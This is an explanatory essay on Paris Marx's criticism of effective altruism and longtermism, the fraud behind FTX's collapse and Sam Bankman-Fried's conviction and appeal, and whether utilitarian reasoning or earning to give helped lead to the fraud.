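# Paris Marx on the FTX collapse, Sam Bankman-Fried and effective altruism

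## Bankman-Fried, effective altruism and the fall of FTX

Paris Marx is a Canadian technology writer who hosts the podcast *Tech Won't Save Us* and wrote *Road to Nowhere* (2022), about what Silicon Valley gets wrong about transport. Around the time the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, Marx, a critic of the technology industry, was attacking effective altruism and longtermism, ideas that FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, professed and funded. In a piece on the crypto crash for The Real News Network, Marx complained that the industry had presented cryptocurrencies as a social good as well as a risky investment. Bankman-Fried similarly promised that his own fortune would do good.

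### The ideas

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. An effective altruist with $5,000 to give away would look for the charity that could save the most lives with it, even if that charity worked in a country the donor had never seen. The movement grew out of the work of Oxford philosophers, including William MacAskill, and its members tend to compare activities by their cost per life saved or per year of healthy life.

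Earning to give means taking a highly paid job to donate much of the income. For example, a graduate who would happily work for a malaria charity becomes a trader instead, and each year gives the charity enough to pay several people to do the work.

Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Its adherents point out that far more people may live in the future than are alive now, so a longtermist with $5,000 to give might fund research into preventing the worst pandemics of the next century rather than buy malaria nets this year. Much longtermist giving goes to reducing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future prospects. An engineered virus that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe, but an earthquake that killed a hundred thousand people would not, because humanity would recover.

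Earning to give is advice about how to get money to donate, while longtermism is a view about where effort and money should go. A person can accept either without the other, and many effective altruists give to global health or animal welfare rather than to work on the far future. Bankman-Fried practised earning to give and funded longtermist causes, so people arguing about what his case proves can easily confuse the two.

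### From a lunch in 2012 to the Future Fund

Hoffower (2022), in *Sam Bankman-Fried was an effective altruism evangelist*, traces the connection to a lunch in 2012. MacAskill, a co-founder of the movement, argued for earning to give, and Bankman-Fried, then an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, seems to have needed little persuasion. After graduating in 2014 he joined Jane Street, a quantitative trading firm, where by his own account he gave about half his salary to animal-welfare organisations and groups building the effective altruism movement. At this stage he looks like a typical example of earning to give and not much like a longtermist. He then worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which MacAskill had helped to found.

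In 2017 he started Alameda Research, a crypto trading firm. He recruited friends from the movement by telling them they could earn a great deal and then give most of it away. Hoffower writes that they reinvested the profits in their own exchange, FTX. It opened in 2019 and made Bankman-Fried a billionaire, with a fortune that peaked at $26.5 billion on paper. MacAskill contacted him in 2021 to check that he still meant to donate.

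Bankman-Fried signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise by very rich people to give away most of their wealth, in June 2022. By then he was already a famous billionaire, and FTX went bankrupt five months later. He planned to keep 1% of his earnings, with a minimum of $100,000 a year.

FTX's charitable side by then had large giving plans but few staff. Beaty and Gamboa (2022), in *Facebook co-founder blames Sam Bankman-Fried's 'effective altruism' mindset for FTX troubles*, describe the FTX Foundation and its longtermist grant-making arm, the FTX Future Fund. Early in 2022 the fund announced plans to give away $100 million and hoped to reach as much as $1 billion within the year. MacAskill advised it without pay. Nick Beckstead, the foundation's chief executive, said in May that about five people worked there and called the set-up "a bit shoestring".

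The largest grantees on the fund's website included organisations at the centre of the movement: the Centre for Effective Altruism, with about $14 million, and Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, with $15 million. Bankman-Fried had once worked at the Centre, and the fund's unpaid adviser had helped to create it. These ties were not secret, and a small movement will produce such overlaps whether or not anyone behaves badly. Still, they show how closely Bankman-Fried's money was connected to the movement's own institutions.

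All these figures need careful reading because press accounts of the scandal mix up announced budgets, promised grants and actual payments.

| Sum | What it was |
|---|---|
| Up to $1 billion | The Future Fund's hope for its giving in 2022 |
| $100 million | What the fund announced that it planned to give |
| About $14 million and $15 million | Awards to the Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview, which do not by themselves show how much cash arrived |
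| $190 million | What the FTX Foundation and related nonprofits said they had already donated, to causes of every kind |

Building a Stronger Future, another foundation that Bankman-Fried funded, had promised the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica $5 million for reporting on pandemic preparedness. ProPublica received a third of the money in February 2022 and expected the rest in yearly instalments until 2024, but the foundation put those payments on hold after the collapse. The Future Fund's leaders resigned on 10 November 2022, the day before the bankruptcy, and warned that there were probably "many committed grants" they could not honour. MacAskill condemned the alleged misuse of customers' money. He wrote that some of FTX's goodwill had come from its association with ideas he had spent his career promoting, and that "if that goodwill laundered fraud, I am ashamed."

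### How customers' money reached Alameda

FTX was a marketplace where customers deposited money and bought and sold cryptocurrencies. By 2022, they traded $10 billion to $15 billion a day. Bankman-Fried repeatedly told customers that FTX kept their deposits safe and did not use them.

The best single account of what happened instead is Parker (2026), the federal appeals court opinion upholding his conviction in *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried*. The opinion takes the trial evidence in the light most favourable to the prosecution, as appeals courts do after a guilty verdict, and much of that evidence came from members of Bankman-Fried's inner circle who had agreed to cooperate with prosecutors. But the judge writes that Bankman-Fried did not meaningfully contest the evidence on appeal. He argued mainly about what the jury had been allowed to hear about losses and repayment.

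Alameda was FTX's largest customer and its main market maker, so it stood ready to buy and sell at quoted prices so that other customers could always find someone to trade with. An exchange has commercial reasons to give such a firm a line of credit, but Bankman-Fried controlled both companies, and their arrangement went well beyond a normal line of credit.

Gary Wang, FTX's co-founder and chief technology officer, testified that some of the money customers thought they were depositing with FTX went into Alameda's bank account. He also told the jury that he and Bankman-Fried had built "special privileges" into FTX's code, which let Alameda withdraw unlimited amounts and gave it a credit line of $65 billion. Unlike an ordinary customer without a loan, Alameda could withdraw money it had never deposited. That money belonged to other customers, whose balances on the screen did not change.

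Some FTX customers had chosen to trade on margin (with borrowed funds), and the defence argued that customers of such a platform give up the use of their assets for a time anyway. Parker dismisses this argument, saying that no customer, whether or not they traded on margin, agreed to have their money moved to Alameda under false pretences.

Bankman-Fried used the money to cover Alameda's losses and to pay for investments, political donations, real estate and a lavish lifestyle. The court did not list charity among these uses, but that does not prove the grants were clean, since the philanthropy drew on the same fortune.

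Alameda's losses became pressing in 2022, when interest rates rose and crypto prices crashed. The firm's net assets fell from more than $40 billion in late 2021 to around $10 billion by June 2022, and lenders were recalling their loans. Caroline Ellison, then running Alameda, testified that Bankman-Fried directed her to repay the lenders with FTX customers' money and to send one of them a false balance sheet that made Alameda look richer. FTX's head of engineering, Nishad Singh, said that Bankman-Fried was "unsurprised" to learn that Alameda was borrowing $13 billion from the exchange. Bankman-Fried testified that he was surprised to learn in October of an $8 billion hole in Alameda's account.

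An exchange in this condition can operate for a long time if few customers want their money at once. On 2 November 2022 a cryptocurrency news site published a version of Alameda's balance sheet, and customers began to withdraw. Withdrawals rose sharply within days. They also reduced the value of Alameda's holdings in cryptocurrencies linked to FTX, which might have helped to cover the withdrawals. Bankman-Fried posted on Twitter that "FTX is fine. Assets are fine." He later deleted the post, and said at trial that he had believed Alameda still had about $10 billion more in assets than in debts. On 11 November a new chief executive replaced him and FTX, unable to meet its customers' withdrawal requests, filed for bankruptcy.

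### Verdict, appeal and the request for a pardon

Prosecutors indicted Bankman-Fried in December 2022. The trial lasted four weeks. On 2 November 2023, the jury found him guilty on all seven counts of fraud and conspiracy after deliberating for less than five hours, which Fortune (2023) called unusually short for a white-collar case of this size. Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him on 28 March 2024 (Bloomberg Law, *Bankman-Fried Sentenced to 25 Years in Prison for FTX Fraud*, 2024) to 25 years in prison and three years of supervised release.

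According to *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced To 25 Years In Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, the fraud took more than $8 billion from customers, more than $1.7 billion from investors in FTX and more than $1.3 billion from lenders to Alameda. The total is about $11 billion, roughly what the judge ordered Bankman-Fried to forfeit. Prosecutors date the scheme from 2019 to 2022. If that is right, the fraud was nearly as old as FTX and was already under way when he signed the Giving Pledge and when the Future Fund announced its budget.

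His main argument on appeal was that FTX and Alameda were short of cash but not of assets, so everyone would eventually have got their money back, and that Judge Kaplan had wrongly kept evidence of this from the jury. The appeals court rejected the argument on 12 June 2026. It relied on *Kousisis v. United States*, a 2025 Supreme Court decision, under which a person who uses a material lie to get someone to hand over money commits fraud, even without intending to cause the victim a financial loss. FTX's customers were therefore victims from the moment Bankman-Fried moved their money to Alameda, and an honest belief that they would get it back was no defence.

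Most customers with recognised claims have received money back, and on paper more than they were owed. EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried's $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026) reports cumulative payments of 105% on customers' allowed claims, counting a round that was due to begin on 31 July 2026. Molly White, who writes a newsletter on the crypto industry, notes that FTX's early investment in the AI company Anthropic substantially helped to pay for this. The percentage makes the outcome look better than it was, because the bankruptcy court valued each holding in dollars at the prices of 11 November 2022, after the crash. Some customers objected that they had missed the later rise in prices. Other claims were still in dispute.

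On 10 September 2026, Bankman-Fried asked the Supreme Court to review his case. He asked whether evidence of victims' losses belongs in a trial of this kind, and whether the forfeiture is so crushing a fine that it breaches the constitution, according to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*. The government had until 16 November to respond. As of 23 October, the court's docket listed no date for a decision on whether to hear the case, according to EconoTimes.

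Bankman-Fried has also asked President Trump for a pardon. He applied in the same week that he lost his appeal, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026). The Senate responded on 15 July with a resolution that he should receive no clemency under any circumstances. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) records that it passed by unanimous consent. The resolution only expresses an opinion, and the decision remains the president's.

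## What Marx wrote and said about effective altruism

Marx had been attacking longtermism for about half a year when FTX failed. On 26 May 2022 they released *The Dangerous Ideology of the Tech Elite w/ Émile P. Torres* (2022), a podcast interview with Torres, a philosopher who writes about human extinction and is one of longtermism's harshest critics. The episode's blurb contains the thesis Marx later put in print, that longtermism gives Silicon Valley billionaires a way to justify ignoring present crises while they accumulate wealth and pursue space colonisation. The links Tech Won't Save Us posted with the episode, which do not mention Bankman-Fried, included Torres's writing on Elon Musk, Marx's own piece on Jeff Bezos's plans for life in space, and a note on Musk's tweets about birth rates.

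Torres returned on 20 October, three weeks before the bankruptcy, for *Don't Fall for the Longtermism Sales Pitch w/ Émile P. Torres* (2022). MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* had come out in August to very favourable press, and the episode discussed the effort to sell effective altruism and longtermism to the public. Marx and Torres also traced the movement's roots to a 1972 article by the philosopher Peter Singer. Singer's best-known argument, as Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* retells it, starts with a child drowning in a river. You could save the child at the cost of an expensive suit, and most people think you must. But a donation can save a child in a poor country for a similar sacrifice, so perhaps you must do that too.

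The clearest evidence of Marx's own views is their New Statesman essay, *Elon Musk's useful philosopher* (2022), in which they make the argument without a guest. The essay reviews MacAskill's book and attacks the movement behind it. It names neither Bankman-Fried nor FTX, but it appeared on 14 November, three days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, and a reader that week could easily have taken it for a comment on the scandal. Marx had publicly made the same case since May.

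Others besides Marx made such a case early. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism, where the far future counts a lot more* (17 October 2022) reported long-standing complaints that effective altruists avoid structural problems "in favor of abstract math". It also mentioned Bankman-Fried's Future Fund, so critics could already have connected him to the movement.

### The argument of the essay

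Marx does not number their premises, but the essay comes down to four claims.

1. Longtermism differs from long-term thinking. Planning decades ahead for poverty or the climate is sensible. Longtermists add that a person who might live a million years from now counts for as much as a person alive today.
2. Trillions of people could live in the future, so counting them equally lets their interests outweigh those of the 8 billion now living.
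3. Longtermists and effective altruists look to private giving to solve problems that call for taxation and state action.
4. The doctrine therefore suits billionaires, who can keep their fortunes, pursue their plans for space and call it morality.

Marx concludes that longtermism is a "dangerous ideology" and that we owe it to ourselves to stop it. Whether longtermism is convenient for rich people needs to be tested separately from whether it is right about future generations, since it could be both.

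### How the future comes to outweigh the present

Marx accepts more of MacAskill's starting point than the essay's tone suggests. They write that it "seems to make sense", and complain that politicians plan for the next election and companies for the next earnings report. MacAskill starts modestly. The Philanthropist's *William MacAskill's latest book is an argument for long-life philanthropy* (2023) sums up his case in three statements, that future people matter, that there may be a great many of them, and that we can improve their lives. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a child walking in the woods cuts herself on glass that someone left there. It makes no difference whether she comes along next week or in a hundred years. "Harm is harm, whenever it occurs," MacAskill writes, in a passage quoted by Ahmed (2022), a philosopher who once taught him.

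Picking up broken glass costs almost nothing, so in that example the present gives up nothing for the future. Money is different, and here Marx has a point. MacAskill ranks choices by expected value, the average outcome of a choice with each possible result weighted by its probability. Suppose a foundation has $10 million (the figures are invented). Spent on malaria nets at $5,000 per life, the money saves 2,000 people. Spent on preventing pandemics, it lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a hundred million. If a trillion people will live provided humanity survives, then

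1,000,000,000,000 × 1/100,000,000 = 10,000 lives,

and the nets lose by five to one. A critical essay in The Philosopher makes the point more generally: even if we discount each future person steeply, the claims of the future still easily outweigh those of the present in a large range of cases.

The weakest part of the sum is the one in a hundred million, because nobody can measure so small a change in the risk of extinction. If the true figure is ten times smaller, the pandemic money saves 1,000 lives on average and the nets save more. This seems a better objection than the one Marx presses, which is that the numbers are absurd. They cite a 2021 paper that MacAskill co-wrote, in which the Milky Way might one day hold 10^45 "digital people" living in computer simulations, and call the idea "ludicrous". It may be, but the sum above used only a trillion people, a total that ten billion ordinary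 humans per lifetime would reach in about ten thousand years.

Marx also objects to what they call "a disturbing utilitarianism" that scores possible futures by their "average value". The phrase seems to come from a formula in the book for comparing lasting changes:

long-term value = significance × persistence × contingency.

Significance is the average value of a state of affairs while it lasts, persistence is how long it lasts, and contingency is how much it depends on what we do now. Someone deciding whether to campaign against a cruel law could use this formula without thinking about distant galaxies. The formula gives more weight to longer-lasting effects, so it directs attention towards the far future, but it isn't a count of everyone who might ever exist.

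### Would MacAskill accept mass suffering now?

In the essay's harshest sentence, Marx writes that MacAskill puts trillions of future people first, even if that means "crises, suffering and mass death" in the near term, as long as the long-term future remains possible. Marx quotes nothing from MacAskill to support this.

If Marx means that MacAskill would cause or welcome mass death for the sake of the future, MacAskill's own book contradicts Marx. In *What We Owe the Future*, he warns that naive calculations in favour of a harmful act are almost never correct in practice, and says it is plausibly wrong to do harm even when it would bring about the best outcome. In tweets after FTX fell, some of which appear in Daily Nous' *FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy* (2022), he wrote that a clear-thinking effective altruist should strongly oppose the idea that the ends justify the means. The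 book is better evidence than the tweets because he published it months earlier, before his best-known follower was suspected of fraud and he had an obvious reason to say this.

Longtermists also have reason to fear near-term disasters, because a war or pandemic that killed hundreds of millions might leave the survivors unable to rebuild. MacAskill devotes a chapter to the collapse of civilisation. Even if recovery were certain, it would be better to reach a good future without a catastrophe on the way.

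But Marx may be making a weaker claim, that longtermists would let people suffer by spending elsewhere the money that could have helped them. That is much harder to deny. In an early draft of a paper on "strong longtermism", MacAskill and his Oxford colleague Hilary Greaves wrote that, when evaluating actions, people could often ignore the effects of the first hundred or even thousand years in the first instance. They dropped that sentence from later versions. It is closer to what Marx alleges than anything Marx quotes from the book, where MacAskill calls the long-term future "a key moral priority", one among several.

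Torres has put the accusation more vividly than Marx. In *How Effective Accelerationism Divides Silicon Valley*, a late 2023 episode of Tech Won't Save Us, Torres told Marx that on the longtermist view, lifting 1.3 billion people out of poverty is good in absolute terms but a "molecule in a drop in the ocean" compared with the value the future could hold. This is Torres's summary of longtermism, not a quotation from MacAskill. Defenders of longtermism had already objected to this kind of summary. Before *What We Owe the Future* came out, one of them answered two essays by Torres in *Response to recent criticisms of longtermism* and accused Torres of misrepresenting the view.

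None of these replies answers Marx directly, but they bring out a confusion that also affects the New Statesman essay, between the claim that the far future matters a great deal and one particular vision of that future, with space colonies and digital minds. A longtermist can instead want a modest, stable human population on Earth for the next million years.

### The repugnant conclusion

Marx writes that MacAskill "supports" the repugnant conclusion. Parfit gave that name to an implication of some theories of population. On these theories, for any population of people with excellent lives, we can imagine a much larger one that is better overall because it contains more total well-being, even though its members have lives barely worth living.

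The argument for it is hard to escape. Suppose there are ten billion people, each with a well-being of 100. In the first step, they all rise to 101, and 990 billion others are added at 1, with lives just worth living. Nobody is worse off, and the newcomers are glad to be alive, so this hardly seems a change for the worse. In the second step, well-being is shared equally and increased a little, so that all 1,000 billion people have 3. This raises both the average and the total, and removes the inequality. If each step is an improvement, then 1,000 billion people at 3 are better than ten billion at 100. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to reject one of the steps or deny that "better than" carries over from one step to the next.

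MacAskill goes through an argument of this type in his book and says he inclines towards accepting the conclusion, so Marx is roughly right about his leaning. MacAskill and more than two dozen other philosophers and economists also signed *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2021), which states that a theory of population can be adequate even if it implies that conclusion. John Broome, the doctoral supervisor whom Marx names as the source of MacAskill's economic way of thinking, signed it too.

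Marx misstates Parfit's conclusion as telling us to "maximise the number of future people", so long as their lives are marginally positive. The conclusion compares two populations. It doesn't say that more people are always better, and a theory that adds up well-being will prefer the smaller population whenever its total is higher. MacAskill doesn't treat the conclusion as certain either. Because he is unsure which theory is true, he suggests counting a new life as an improvement only if it is somewhat better than barely worth living. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since an enormous population just above the new threshold could still rank above a small, flourishing one.

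MacAskill does need the claim that creating happy people is good in itself. Many people's intuitions go against it, since they favour making existing people happier but are neutral about creating new happy people. One of MacAskill's replies is that few of us are neutral about creating a person whose life would be miserable, so it is odd to be neutral only about the happy ones. The philosopher Kieran Setiya answers that we should welcome people once they are born, without having to think beforehand that their birth would improve the world. The reviewer in City Journal asks how adding something good, with nothing bad attached, could fail to be an improvement. Marx skips this dispute, though it gives a reader who dislikes the repugnant conclusion the most material for an objection.

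Marx says MacAskill argues that people "need to have many more" children. MacAskill does list having children among the ways to do good, but he treats it as a personal choice rather than a duty.

### Philanthropy, taxation and the state

Marx's best evidence that effective altruists favour donations over political action is a passage in which MacAskill writes that solving climate change requires companies like Shell to go out of business. Marx briefly wonders whether MacAskill will propose nationalisation, or some other way for the state to phase out fossil fuels, but then reports that the method MacAskill proposes is "donating to effective nonprofits". Marx sees the same way of thinking in MacAskill's question about why governments did not let people buy Covid-19 vaccines "on the free market", and in his interest in charter cities, which make their own laws outside normal state authority.

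The climate passage is weaker evidence than it looks. Donations to MacAskill's example of an effective climate nonprofit, the Clean Air Task Force, largely fund efforts to get governments to adopt better energy policies. He also names political activism as one of the most valuable things a person can do besides donating. Marx calls charter cities a "libertarian fever dream", but in the sentence Marx quotes, MacAskill says that "almost every social structure we can imagine" could have one, which presumably includes socialist structures.

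He does not consistently favour free markets either. The reviewer at Econlib, a pro-market site, noted that he favours deregulation in some areas, such as letting researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test new medicines, but suspected that he would like "much more regulation of other technologies". Torres made a similar point on Marx's podcast in 2023, saying that longtermists come from a libertarian tradition but want the state to step in where a technology might destroy humanity, and perhaps only there.

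On taxes, Marx says that "the altruist crew" want the affluent to keep their fortunes so that they can donate some of the money. Marx cites no effective altruist who holds this view. They do quote Bill Gates, from a 2007 speech at Harvard about finding approaches that generate "profits for business and votes for politicians", but as an example of a rich man who would like the movement's ideas. Effective altruists ask rich people to give away far more than most of them do. The donor still decides where that money goes, though, whereas voters would have some say in how it was spent if it were taxed.

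Marx's complaint holds up on this point, though other critics have made it more carefully. Crooked Timber's *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (2022) faults MacAskill for a "cavalier attitude toward injustice" and a lack of theoretical interest in politics. That is a fairer charge than saying he wants charity to replace the state, because a writer can support lobbying and regulation and still have little to say about why some people have billions to give away.

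### Why billionaires like it

Marx shows that some very rich people like longtermism. Musk promoted MacAskill's book as "a close match for my philosophy". Musk wants to settle Mars, and Bezos wants a trillion people in floating space colonies. Marx says longtermism gives these plans "a seemingly moral (and scholarly) makeover".

How much harm this does depends on whether the ideas change what billionaires do. In the 2023 episode, Torres described Musk as someone who already wanted to colonise space and merge humans with AI, and then found an ideology that made this look like the most moral thing a person could do. Marx agreed that these ideas offer "a real view from the top of the pyramid", from people who have won at capitalism and don't want anyone to challenge their position. But if Musk wanted to colonise Mars before he had heard of longtermism, he would still want to without MacAskill.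 On that account longtermism is an excuse, which is a reason to distrust Musk when he invokes it but little reason to call the doctrine itself dangerous.

Money given because of longtermism would be better evidence. The most obvious example in 2022 was the Future Fund, which Marx left out of the essay. Other critics said more about the fund's founder, Bankman-Fried. GISME's *Is the effective altruism movement in trouble?*, from an institute at Georgetown University, lists him among longtermism's advocates and describes longtermism as "a powerful rhetorical device" that lets tech billionaires fund their pet projects.

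In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, the philosopher Alice Crary says this kind of complaint, that longtermists flatter their donors, is correct "as far as it goes" but "desperately incomplete". She thinks the philosophy itself is uncritical of existing institutions. If she is right, longtermism would have the same fault even with no billionaires involved. Marx touches on this in their remarks on charter cities and Shell, but spends more of the essay on the people MacAskill associates with.

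### FTX in the December episode

Marx discussed the collapse with Molly White on 22 December 2022, in *FTX Goes to Zero w/ Molly White* (2022). By then Bankman-Fried had been arrested, and two of his closest colleagues had pleaded guilty. Marx and White covered the state of the crypto industry, the fall of FTX and Alameda, and what would happen to Bankman-Fried.

Marx's complaint about crypto was that the industry had sold people speculative assets on false promises and left ordinary buyers to bear the loss. This fits people who bought tokens near the top of the market, since no court will refund a fall in price. It fits FTX's depositors less well, since they lost access to their money through fraud, not a fall in prices. In either case, the complaint would apply equally to a crypto company whose founder had never given to charity.

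Effective altruism appears in the episode's notes mainly through two links. One leads to private messages between Bankman-Fried and Kelsey Piper, a journalist whom the notes describe as an effective altruist and his "supposed friend". According to the notes, the messages were published after his arrest, but Piper published them in mid-November, about four weeks before it. The other link leads to the New Statesman essay. Marx evidently thought the essay would help listeners make sense of FTX, but it contains nothing about Bankman-Fried, fraud or earning to give.

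## Did earning to give lead to the fraud?

Within days of the bankruptcy, other critics were blaming effective altruism for what Bankman-Fried had done. Some meant that the movement's ideas caused the fraud, because he believed them and acted on them. Others meant that the ideas permit this kind of fraud, whether or not they motivated him. The mildest complaint was that the movement gave a dishonest man a good reputation.

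Critics often switch between these accusations, though each needs different evidence. The claim that the ideas caused the fraud requires evidence about Bankman-Fried's motives. Whether the ideas permit fraud depends only on what they imply, and he could have stolen for his own reasons either way. A movement can also improve a thief's reputation while sincerely condemning theft, as a hospital does when it unknowingly names a ward after one. MacAskill partly conceded this last charge in his remark about laundered fraud.

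### Who accused the movement of what

Marx comes closest to making the complaint about reputation, since their remark about a moral makeover for billionaires' plans is easy to apply to Bankman-Fried. But Marx's essay does not accuse effective altruism of causing or permitting his fraud.

Torres did make those accusations, six days after Marx's essay appeared. Most of Torres's Salon commentary, *What the Sam Bankman-Fried debacle can teach us about "longtermism"* (2022), is about what longtermism permits. Torres separates the moderate longtermism of MacAskill's book from a "radical" version that puts reducing existential risk before everything else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated that the future could hold 10^58 people, and Torres fears that believers could use such numbers to excuse almost any harm.

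Torres borrows an example from Olle Häggström, who is broadly sympathetic to longtermism. In Häggström's example, the head of the CIA tells the president that someone in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity with it. One millionth of 10^58 future lives is 10^52, so a president who trusted the arithmetic might destroy all of Germany to stop one unknown person. The same reasoning could excuse taking customers' deposits, which is a much smaller harm.

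According to the article's subtitle, longtermism "led to fraud". Torres is more careful in the text, writing of Bankman-Fried that this worldview "may have led him to believe that a little fraud" was acceptable for the greater good. The supporting evidence is thin. Bankman-Fried had told the New Yorker that he was committed to longtermism and never to the global poor, which shows where he wanted to give money but doesn't explain why he stole it.

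Others made the link without hedging. The Intrinsic Perspective's *FTX* called Bankman-Fried "in many ways, a creation" and likened him to Frankenstein's monster. Vice's *OK, WTF Is Longtermism* put effective altruism's questions about doing good at the "core" of his fall. It also described the movement's basic idea as getting as rich and powerful as possible, which mistakes one piece of career advice for the whole movement.

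The law professor Michael Dorf suggests in *Sam Bankman-Fried and the thread that runs from effective altruism to libertarianism* (Dorf on Law, 2023) that Bankman-Fried was a genuine effective altruist who broke the law in his zeal to earn more and give it away. Dorf's column *Maybe Sam Bankman-Fried Is an Altruist and a Crook* (Verdict, 2023) compares Bankman-Fried to Robin Hood, though Dorf notes that the comparison works only if Bankman-Fried really meant to give away nearly all his wealth.

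### When a donor should gamble

Most people are right to avoid large gambles with their own money, because a second million dollars improves their lives much less than the first. But for a donor, the second million spent on malaria nets may save about as many children as the first.

Bankman-Fried reasoned this way. On FTX's podcast in 2020, he said that extra money soon stops mattering to an individual, but "that's a lot less true of donating", where "more is always better". The financial journalist David Morris quotes these remarks in *“Earn to Give” and the Ethics of Mediocrity*, a published draft chapter of a book on the fraud.

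Suppose he was right, and every extra dollar given does as much good as the last. Then a donor should simply choose whatever gives the highest expected sum. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that MacAskill co-founded, used an example of this when it released an interview with Bankman-Fried in April 2022. A donor can have $1 billion for certain, or a 10% chance of $15 billion. The gamble is worth

0.10 × $15 billion = $1.5 billion

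on average, so the donor should take it, even though nine times in ten it leaves nothing to give.

The argument depends on every dollar doing equal good. For the gamble to be better, $15 billion must do more than ten times as much good as $1 billion, so the other $14 billion must do, on average, at least 64% as much good per dollar as the first billion. That might be true for malaria or extreme poverty. It is much less plausible for preventing engineered pandemics, where a new $15 billion fund might have more money than all other donors combined and would soon run out of excellent projects. After FTX fell, the interviewer withdrew the advice and said he would lean towards the certain billion. He also pointed out that a foundation that gambles its whole endowment can leave its grantees stranded with half-finished work.

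The problem is clearer when the bet is repeated. Suppose a donor has $1 billion and can bet it all at double or nothing, with a 51% chance of winning. Each bet multiplies the expected amount by 2 × 0.51 = 1.02, so a donor who cares only about the expected amount should keep betting.

| Bets in a row | Expected sum | Sum if every bet wins | Chance of having anything left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.02 billion | $2 billion | 51% |
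| 5 | $1.10 billion | $32 billion | 3.5% |
| 10 | $1.22 billion | $1,024 billion | 0.12% |

After ten bets the average has grown by about 22%, but the donor has lost everything in roughly 839 cases out of 840. The whole average comes from one enormous and very unlikely fortune. Bankman-Fried accepted this risk. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed MacAskill for Clearer Thinking's *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?* (2024), recalled Bankman-Fried saying in effect that he would stake the entire world on a bet with a slightly positive expected value.

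### From gambling to stealing

A donor who takes those bets with their own money may be foolish, but they haven't stolen from anyone. At worst, they will have nothing left to give. Earning to give, even with complete indifference to risk, is very different from spending other people's deposits.

It takes a further premise to get there, which an example with invented figures brings out. A trader secretly takes $1 billion of customers' money and bets it at double or nothing. If the bet wins, the trader puts the money back and gives the other billion to charity. If it loses, the customers lose $1 billion. Say that a dollar does ten times as much good in the charity's hands as in a customer's. Then even a 10% chance of winning is enough, because

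0.10 × 10 − 0.90 × 1 = +0.1.

The sum favours a theft that would ruin the customers nine times out of ten. To act on it, the trader has to think that only the total matters and that the customers' lack of consent is irrelevant. Philosophers call this act-utilitarianism, the view that the right act is whichever one produces the most well-being. The trader also has to leave out what happens when the theft is discovered, which is that the grants stop and people lose trust in everyone connected with the trader.

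Dorf thinks effective altruism has the first of these assumptions built in, because it is "rooted in some version of act-utilitarianism". He has a point about many of its members. Torres puts the share of utilitarians in the movement at 70% or more. But utilitarians have a standard reply, which MacAskill traces to John Stuart Mill. People are bad at such calculations, especially when they stand to gain, so even someone who cares only about results should obey firm rules against lying and stealing. MacAskill had warned against doing harm for the sake of good ends in his own book, the movement's best-known statement of its ideas, so it is hard to argue that the book permits this fraud. A member who ignored the warnings and relied only on the calculations could still persuade himself that the fraud was justified.

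Bankman-Fried knew about the warnings. MacAskill told Greenberg that before FTX existed, someone had shared an essay on Facebook in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that for humans the ends do not justify the means. Bankman-Fried commented that this was obvious and asked why anyone would share it.

Ellison, by contrast, testified at the trial that Bankman-Fried had told her that rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" did not hold up within utilitarianism, and that what mattered was maximising utility. Her testimony is the best evidence that ideas motivated him. She was a cooperating witness hoping for a lighter sentence, but she had no obvious need to invent a philosophical view for him. However, the view she described was utilitarianism without those rules, which he could have held even if he had never heard of earning to give. According to MacAskill, Bankman-Fried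 had grown up in a household that judged acts by their consequences, and had joined discussions on a utilitarian web forum before the two men met.

Morris sees a shorter path from earning to give to theft. He writes that Bankman-Fried took its logic further and "Gave money he hadn't Earned". Morris compares this to leverage, or investing with borrowed funds, and calls the customers' withdrawals "the world's biggest margin call" (a margin call is a lender's demand for more cash when a trade goes wrong). The comparison fails because a margin lender has agreed to lend and charges for the risk, while FTX's customers thought they were storing their money.

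### Did he believe any of it?

All of this helps explain the fraud only if Bankman-Fried was sincere. Kelsey Piper asked him in private messages, which she later published, whether "the ethics stuff" had been "mostly a front". He said yes, then added that this was "not *all* of it" but "a lot".

Many readers took this as a confession that his altruism was fake. If it was, the movement gave him a good reputation but probably not a motive. But commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Kelsey Piper's recent interview of SBF* noticed that Piper had asked a narrower question, whether one should refuse to do unethical things even for a good end. On that reading, he was pretending to respect the rules and may have been serious about the altruism. That would fit Ellison's testimony and support the critics who blame his ideas.

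The messages cannot settle the question, because Bankman-Fried wrote them within days of losing his company and had been lying to customers for years. His lawyers tried to keep them from the jury, arguing that they were off-the-cuff musings. Prosecutors replied that he was more likely to be truthful with someone he trusted in a conversation he thought was private, and the judge let the jury see them, as White reported in *The FTX trial, day eleven*. The jury had to decide whether he had deceived people for their money, which he could have done whether or not he sincerely wanted to give it away.

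MacAskill and Greenberg both think Bankman-Fried was sincere. MacAskill said that if he was faking, it was "the most wild long con ever", because he took up these ideas well before they were popular, when there was little to gain from them.

Where the money went is some evidence of motive. Peter Easton, an accounting professor who traced it for the prosecution, found that at least $384 million of FTX's $500 million investment in Anthropic came from customers, as did all of a $292 million investment in a trading firm. Someone trying to multiply a fortune before giving it away might invest stolen money this way, but so might any reckless financier. The $16.4 million of investors' money spent on a property in the Bahamas for Bankman-Fried's parents is harder to explain as altruism.

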